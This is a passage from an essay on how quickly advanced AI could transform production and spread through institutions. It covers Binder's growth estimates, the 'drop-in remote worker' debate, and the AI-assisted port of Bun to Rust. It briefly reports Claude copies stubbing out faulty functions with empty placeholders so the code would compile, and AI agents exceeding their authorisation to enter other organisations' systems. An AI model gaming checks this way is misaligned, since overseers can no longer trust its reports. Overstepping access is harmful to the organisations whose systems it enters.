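An example with invented figures shows why such growth could be fast. Suppose every $1 of industrial equipment produces 90 cents' worth of goods a year, and 10 cents' worth of equipment wears out. If people consume 80% of the goods, 18 cents' worth remains for new equipment. Ten cents' worth replaces what wore out, so the stock grows by 8% a year and doubles in nine years. If all the goods are instead new equipment, the stock grows by 80% a year and doubles in 14 months.

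Today nobody would invest that much, because there would be no workers to operate the new machines. Binder estimated the maximum growth rate from official US tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. If it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months.

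Construction delays slow this growth. In the example, if all new equipment took an extra year to build, industry would double about every 20 months instead of every 14. If it all took an extra four years, as a chip factory might, industry would double every three years. Binder includes construction delays in one version of his estimate and still gets a doubling time well under two years, because most equipment is much quicker to build than a chip factory.

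The economy would take time to reach this pace. Binder expects total production to take several years to double once AI can do all human cognitive work. Investors would first have to compete for existing machine tools and construction workers, and physical goods would become more expensive in the short run. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

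Some researchers expect much faster growth later. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry that doubles every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally factories build things atom by atom. The first phase could begin before there are many robots, because an AI could guide an inexperienced builder through a phone or headset. But nobody knows how to build factories that work atom by atom, and even Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which was built exceptionally fast, took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production.

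Some readers of Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* thought it too cautious. One argued that the fastest reproduction found in living things shouldn't be treated as an upper limit for machines, because evolution may not have found the best possible design. The objection is fair, but it includes no estimate of how long people or AI would take to design machines that reproduce faster.

#### Doubts about annual doubling

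A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder's calculation does require AI to control robots as well as people control their hands, owners to put most of their output into growth instead of consumption, and governments to allow mines, factories and power lines to spread far faster than they do now.

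Binder expects competition to discourage countries from restricting robots, because a country that did would fall behind one that didn't. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* lists the instability of such restraint among the interview's topics. The argument is strongest for weapons and energy, where falling behind is dangerous, and weaker for ordinary goods, because a rich country may prefer to consume more or preserve its landscape.

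Natural resources seem a less serious obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had doubled a few times, and Binder estimates that an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years.

Tasks that robots cannot do are harder to dismiss as a limit on growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers from the other 19 could move to that one. But they would have to learn it first, and if the task were installing chipmaking equipment or certifying nuclear plants, few of them could do it soon. Growth could then stall long before production had risen 20-fold.

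Binder also calls a few years of slow diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if adoption takes three years, but it assumes that people who expect adoption to take 30 years are wrong.

#### One year or ten

How soon robots changed everyday life would depend on their initial output and how quickly it doubled. The table shows how long an automated sector would take to match all of today's physical output if its doubling time stayed constant.

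| Doubling time | Starting at 0.1% of today's output | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
| One year | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Two years | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| Ten years | 100 years | 33 years |

Even if its output doubles every year, an automated sector that starts at about a thousandth of today's economy needs a decade to match it. The sector would be easy to overlook for most of that time, since after five years it would produce only about 3% of today's output. Converting existing factories would shorten that time because the sector would start larger. With a doubling time of ten years, robots would take decades to transform production even if they began with a tenth of it.

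Binder estimates that raising the whole world to the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. That adds another 3.3 doublings, which would take about three years if output doubles every year and 33 if it doubles every ten years. The balance of power could shift much sooner. A country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival at the faster rate, but only 15% more at the slower one.

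## Whether advanced AI would remove the barriers to its own use

Even a superintelligent system would have to wait for factories to be built and drug trials to finish. But electric motors and computers spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them, redesign factories and retrain staff, and an advanced AI might do most of that learning itself. A sufficiently capable AI could read a company's manuals, learn its software, ask employees how they do their work, and change its own methods when something went wrong. If so, the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast it would spread.

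### An AI that joins the firm like an employee

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a system as a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. A company would give it an account, let it read internal documents and old messages, and assign it projects that take a person weeks. He thought GPT-4 was already clever enough for a good part of many jobs, but compared it to a new employee five minutes after arriving, who knows nothing about the company. To become a useful colleague, an AI would have to learn about the company, work on a problem for much longer than a few minutes, and operate a computer as a person does. He expected AI to be able to do this by the end of 2027.

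Until drop-in AI workers exist, firms would have to change their routines and build special software to get much value from AI. Aschenbrenner thought this could take longer than inventing the drop-in workers. An insurer might spend three years fitting chatbots into its claims department, and then a system might arrive that could have worked there without those changes. The economic gains from AI could therefore stay small for years and then jump, an effect he compared to a sonic boom.

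On this view, shallow use of AI in 2026 is weak evidence of how fast a drop-in worker would spread. The view is hard to test in advance because its opponents also expect small gains today. But it implies that each new generation of models should take less work to fit into a firm. Researchers could check this by recording how many hours of engineering it takes before AI does useful work for a new customer.

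The comparison with an employee supports both sides. A firm has to train every person it hires, but it could train one AI to handle claims and then make a thousand copies, paying for the training once. But firms also limit what new employees can do. A bank might let a new loan officer approve only small loans and check her decisions for a year before raising her limit. If banks treated AI the same way, they would still need time to build up trust, and one bad decision would cast doubt on every copy.

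The AI Futures Project argues more broadly, in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that they focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. To install an older program that predicts sepsis, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay the developer, hire specialists to connect the software and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type a question. The project calls current models "near-trivial to integrate" because they are general and work through ordinary language.

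Its example of an aggressive adopter is the social network X, which released an untested update of its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. This is evidence that companies don't always wait for proof of reliability and that a public failure doesn't always drive users away. But X did not need a regulator's permission to release a chatbot, and its users lost little when the answers were wrong. A hospital that used an untested system could kill patients and lose its licence.

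### Which delays would disappear

Some of the usual delays are problems of knowledge or effort, which a capable AI could solve. Others exist because somebody has the right to decide, or has to wait and see what happens.

| Source of delay | What a capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Teach each person individually, or do the work itself | People's willingness to rely on it |
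| Old software and scattered records | Translate programs, match records, use screens designed for people | Permission to see the data, and checks on live systems |
| Workflow design | Propose and simulate new ways to organise the work | Agreement among managers and staff |
| Legal authority | Prepare applications and draft new rules | A decision by a regulator or legislature |
| Liability | Keep records and find errors | Someone who has to pay for any harm |
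| Consent | Explain the choices | The right of patients, customers and employees to refuse |
| Physical trials | Design shorter trials | Time to observe the results |

Suppose a hospital would need three years to let AI run its admissions. It would spend 24 months on software, training and new procedures, and 12 on legal approval and a supervised trial. If AI cut the 24 months to one, the hospital would finish in 13 months instead of 36. Even a perfect AI could then save only one more month, unless the hospital or its regulators changed the approval process or the trial.

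Once a drop-in AI worker exists, people who expect a delay of decades have to explain it mainly by law, liability, consent and trials. A year of approval wouldn't account for decades, so they need cases where institutions would refuse for a very long time, or where each approval covers so little that firms need many in a row. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation or social choice could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay criticizing Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they make good points about slow diffusion where safety is critical.

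The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help with legal barriers too, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. An AI could prepare a flawless application or show a minister how many people were dying because of a delay. But a professional association could use an equally good AI to write objections, just as opposing lawyers both use AI to write motions. The official would then have more to read and might take longer to decide.

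The project also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's use of self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so there is no fundamental reason why a machine should need two decades. This is a fair point about learning to drive, but much of the delay came from proving that the cars were safe. Authorities license teenagers after a short test and accept that young drivers crash much more often per mile than older ones, but they have required far more evidence for driverless cars. An AI that learned as quickly as a teenager would still have to provide that evidence, unless authorities came to trust a short test for machines as well.

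### A code migration in 11 days

Many organisations keep old software because replacing it would be slow and risky. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case in which AI made replacement much easier. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Bun kept having memory errors that the programming language Rust would catch before release, but its 535,496 lines of code were in another language, Zig. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it, with all other improvements on hold. The team would never have done that. In May 2026 he translated the code in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once.

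Sumner first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating each kind of Zig code, then tested the guide on three of the 1,448 files. For the rest, one copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, and Sumner told them to assume it was wrong. The first full version produced about 16,000 errors when the copies tried to compile it. They fixed these errors, then ran Bun's tests and made repairs until every test passed on all six types of computer.

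The copies also needed supervision. At first they undid each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, compares this to one engineer's annual salary at a mid-sized American company. At that rate, three engineers would have cost $495,000 for a year. The port cost about a third as much, not counting Sumner's own time, and took about a thirtieth as long.

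Claude was fast because Sumner could run many copies, not because each copy was efficient. Together the copies wrote 690 million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Aschenbrenner equates human thinking with about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in a 40-hour week. On that very rough conversion, the copies did 55 years of thinking to replace three years of human work.

Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and supplied an unreleased model, so the account is also good publicity for the company. But the new version is real. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version runs on millions of devices.

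#### Why the port was unusually easy

The new version of Bun had to behave like the old one, so nobody had to decide what it should do. Bun's tests made more than a million checks and were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Sumner knew the code thoroughly and could approve the result himself. Gergely thinks other teams can repeat the process if they have an engineer like Sumner, very strong tests and a large budget. He quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds the model best at hard tasks with "clear reward functions".

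A bank's 30-year-old payment system may have few tests, and the people who wrote it may have retired. AI could write the missing tests and compare the old and new systems on millions of past payments. But when the results differed, someone would have to know whether the old result was a mistake or reflected a rule that customers relied on. The bank would probably also run both systems side by side for months before switching.

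The port of Bun also required some of this caution. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced even though every test had passed. His team has fixed all of them. Claude Code adopted the new version about five weeks after he finished it. On 8 July, almost eight weeks after the port, the general public could still get it only as a preview. The team had spent about five times as long on checking and release as on the translation. Still, the whole process took weeks instead of more than a year, which is strong evidence that AI can reduce the time it takes to migrate well-tested software.

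### Work that is harder to check

Most organisations have far fewer than a million automatic checks on their work. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These people did not wait for their institutions to reorganise, and some were breaking company policy.

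The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, in which only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys probably differed in their questions or in the kinds of doctor they reached. Either way, most of this use leaves a professional in charge. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, which keeps lawyers responsible but doesn't stop them from using chatbots. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people need little training to take advice from AI, but they don't show how soon institutions would let it decide alone.

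Fast adoption also doesn't prove that a tool works. The project mentions a 2025 study in which AI made programmers slower, and argues that if people adopt harmful tools this quickly, they will adopt useful ones even faster. That is plausible, but it also means that the number of users can rise for years without any gain in output.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has better evidence about integration. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised pesticide advice. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies have begun to accept that they must do the slow work of adoption themselves.

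If models could already learn a customer's organisation and connect themselves to its systems, OpenAI would have little reason to pay engineers to do it. The number of these engineers per customer would be a useful measure of progress towards a drop-in worker. A fall in that number would be stronger evidence than another code migration, because advice to a farm, unlike migrated code, can't be checked with an automatic test.

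### New firms in place of old ones

AI could also transform an industry whose established firms never learn to use it, if new firms built around AI take their customers. This possibility came up in February 2026 in an argument about a widely read scenario by the research firm Citrini, in which AI rapidly destroys office jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, thought the scenario confused technology that improves itself with adoption that speeds itself up.

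Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a note by Frank Flight, argues that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Flight expects AI to spread along an S-shaped curve, because organisations are expensive to change and later adopters gain less than early ones. He also thinks computing power would limit the pace. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use today, so its price would rise. Once the computing power for a task cost more than paying a person to do it, firms would keep the person.

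Three days later, the economist Eric Crampton replied on his blog in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to Joseph Schumpeter's account of how new firms destroy old ones. Crampton agreed with Flight that institutions are slow, but asked whether firms that use AI well would drive out those that don't. Flight's evidence was that daily use of AI at work had been stable, but Crampton pointed out that a small share of workers could account for a large share of the market.

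Suppose new AI-based firms produce ten times as much per worker as old firms and have won 30% of an industry's sales. They would employ only about 4% of its workers, so a survey of workers would find hardly any heavy use of AI. Economists who want to test Crampton's idea should therefore measure sales as well as employment.

How long this takes depends on how much faster the new firms grow. The table assumes that they start with 1% of the market.

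| Yearly growth in new firms' sales relative to old firms' | Years to reach half the market |
|---|---|
| 25% | 21 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 6.6 |
| 200% | 4.2 |

Online shops grew much more slowly than this. Amazon began selling books in 1995, yet online sales were only about 16% of American retail in 2024. Amazon had to build warehouses and delivery networks, which an AI-based accounting firm would not need. But customers can also be slow to leave a supplier they know, particularly if they have a long contract or would have to move their records.

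Crampton himself notes that very productive and much less productive firms coexist in the same industry. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. So a twofold advantage has often not been enough to drive competitors out. To displace old firms, AI would have to give new firms a larger advantage, or one that old firms found harder to copy.

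There is little sign of mass displacement so far. Kim and Koning found that AI startups are leaner than comparable firms, but this does not show how many customers they have won. Applications to start American businesses were rising quickly when Flight wrote, though not necessarily because of AI. In app stores, where new companies face few barriers, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in their total use. Crampton's own example is a single blogger who used Claude to make better charts than he had seen from New Zealand's statistics office.

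#### When new firms need permission

New firms cannot take customers from old ones if the law forbids them to offer the service, as American rules on legal work often do. England has been more open, and in 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. The firm's solicitors remain accountable for the work, clients have to approve each step, and the regulator did not let the system propose case law.

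Government purchasing can also keep new firms out. In 2016 the software company Palantir sued the US Army for planning to commission a new intelligence system without properly considering products already on the market. Palantir won in court that year, but the Army did not choose its product until 2019. A startup with a better AI system but less money might not survive a three-year wait.

These barriers sometimes collapse. Uber began carrying passengers in many cities without the licences that taxis needed, and became so popular that most authorities changed their rules instead of banning it. Within about five years, New York's taxi licences had lost most of their value. It helped that passengers could judge the service themselves and that any driver with a car could join. A company selling unapproved cancer treatment or running an unlicensed bank would be much less likely to win over the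 authorities, because customers often cannot detect poor quality until it has seriously harmed them.

### Large effects from a few users

The AI Futures Project expects a few powerful users to account for the largest effects of AI, so it questions whether hours of use measure AI's importance. In April 2025, journalists noticed that new American tariffs resembled the results of a formula that popular chatbots suggested. The government denied using AI to calculate them. If an official had used it, a few minutes with a chatbot would have affected world trade without changing the results of a survey of working hours.

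AI companies face the fewest obstacles to using AI. Their staff know the models well, and no regulator has to approve most of their internal uses. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this estimate covered only one company's research. Aschenbrenner expects that if AI research became fully automated, the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems and speed up everything else. A laboratory could therefore build a superintelligent system while most offices still used chatbots to write emails. But the laboratory would then have to get its inventions into hospitals and factories it did not control.

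Armed forces control their own weapons, training and operations, so they could change quickly if their commanders wanted to. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The AI Futures Project notes that in its own scenario this did not happen until late 2026. The contracts show that the department is interested in the models, but they don't show that soldiers depend on them. Palantir's experience suggests that peacetime purchasing can take years, though war can make it much faster. In early 2022 Ukraine's army used small numbers of drones, mostly consumer models, and by 2024 the country was making more than a million drones a year.

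Attackers need no permission, and slow adoption by everyone else can help them. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and England's health service had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An AI that found such flaws quickly would give attackers an advantage wherever defenders took months to respond. In 2026 AI companies also disclosed several incidents in which their own agents exceeded their authorisation and entered other organisations' systems.

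### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such scenarios by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". In a 2025 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that fears about AGI often confuse the two. A system might be capable of running an electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it to the controls. Society can limit what an AI does, however well it scores on tests, by deciding which accounts, machines and money it may use.

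For this reason they reject the comparison between AGI and the atomic bomb. An explosion proved at once that the bomb worked, and the bomb affected the war within weeks. They expect no such moment with AGI, and think its effects would depend on decisions people make after its release. They also doubt that one country could hold a lasting lead, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models and new methods spread quickly between countries.

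A short lead matters more when progress is faster. If a leading country's AI doubles in some measure of capability every year, a rival six months behind is at about 70% of the leader's level. If it doubles every month, the rival is at less than 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about rival countries is therefore much stronger if self-improvement stays weak.

The distinction between capability and power is most reassuring when an AI needs somebody's cooperation. A hospital can refuse to let it prescribe drugs, and a bank can refuse to let it move money. Such refusals give less protection against an AI that can break into the hospital's computers, because the hospital no longer controls what it can reach. The distinction is also less reassuring when the AI's user already has power, since an army with its own missiles or a company with its own data centres needs only the extra capability.

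Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences around the AI, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Such defences could improve as fast as attacks, but a hospital that takes two months to install a fix would still be exposed. They leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and works differently from civilian use.

The argument for slow diffusion applies mainly to effects that require many organisations to change, such as higher productivity across the economy, better care in ordinary hospitals or the replacement of most office workers. It gives no comparable reason to expect a long delay before AI speeds up research inside a laboratory, changes a war or helps someone carry out a major cyberattack. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their policy advice. They think governments should adjust safety and security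 measures as AI gains new capabilities, but can adjust policies for workers in response to observed changes in the labour market. The advice about workers makes sense if displacement is gradual. If Aschenbrenner is right about a sudden jump, governments that wait for labour-market data will start to help only after many people have lost their jobs.
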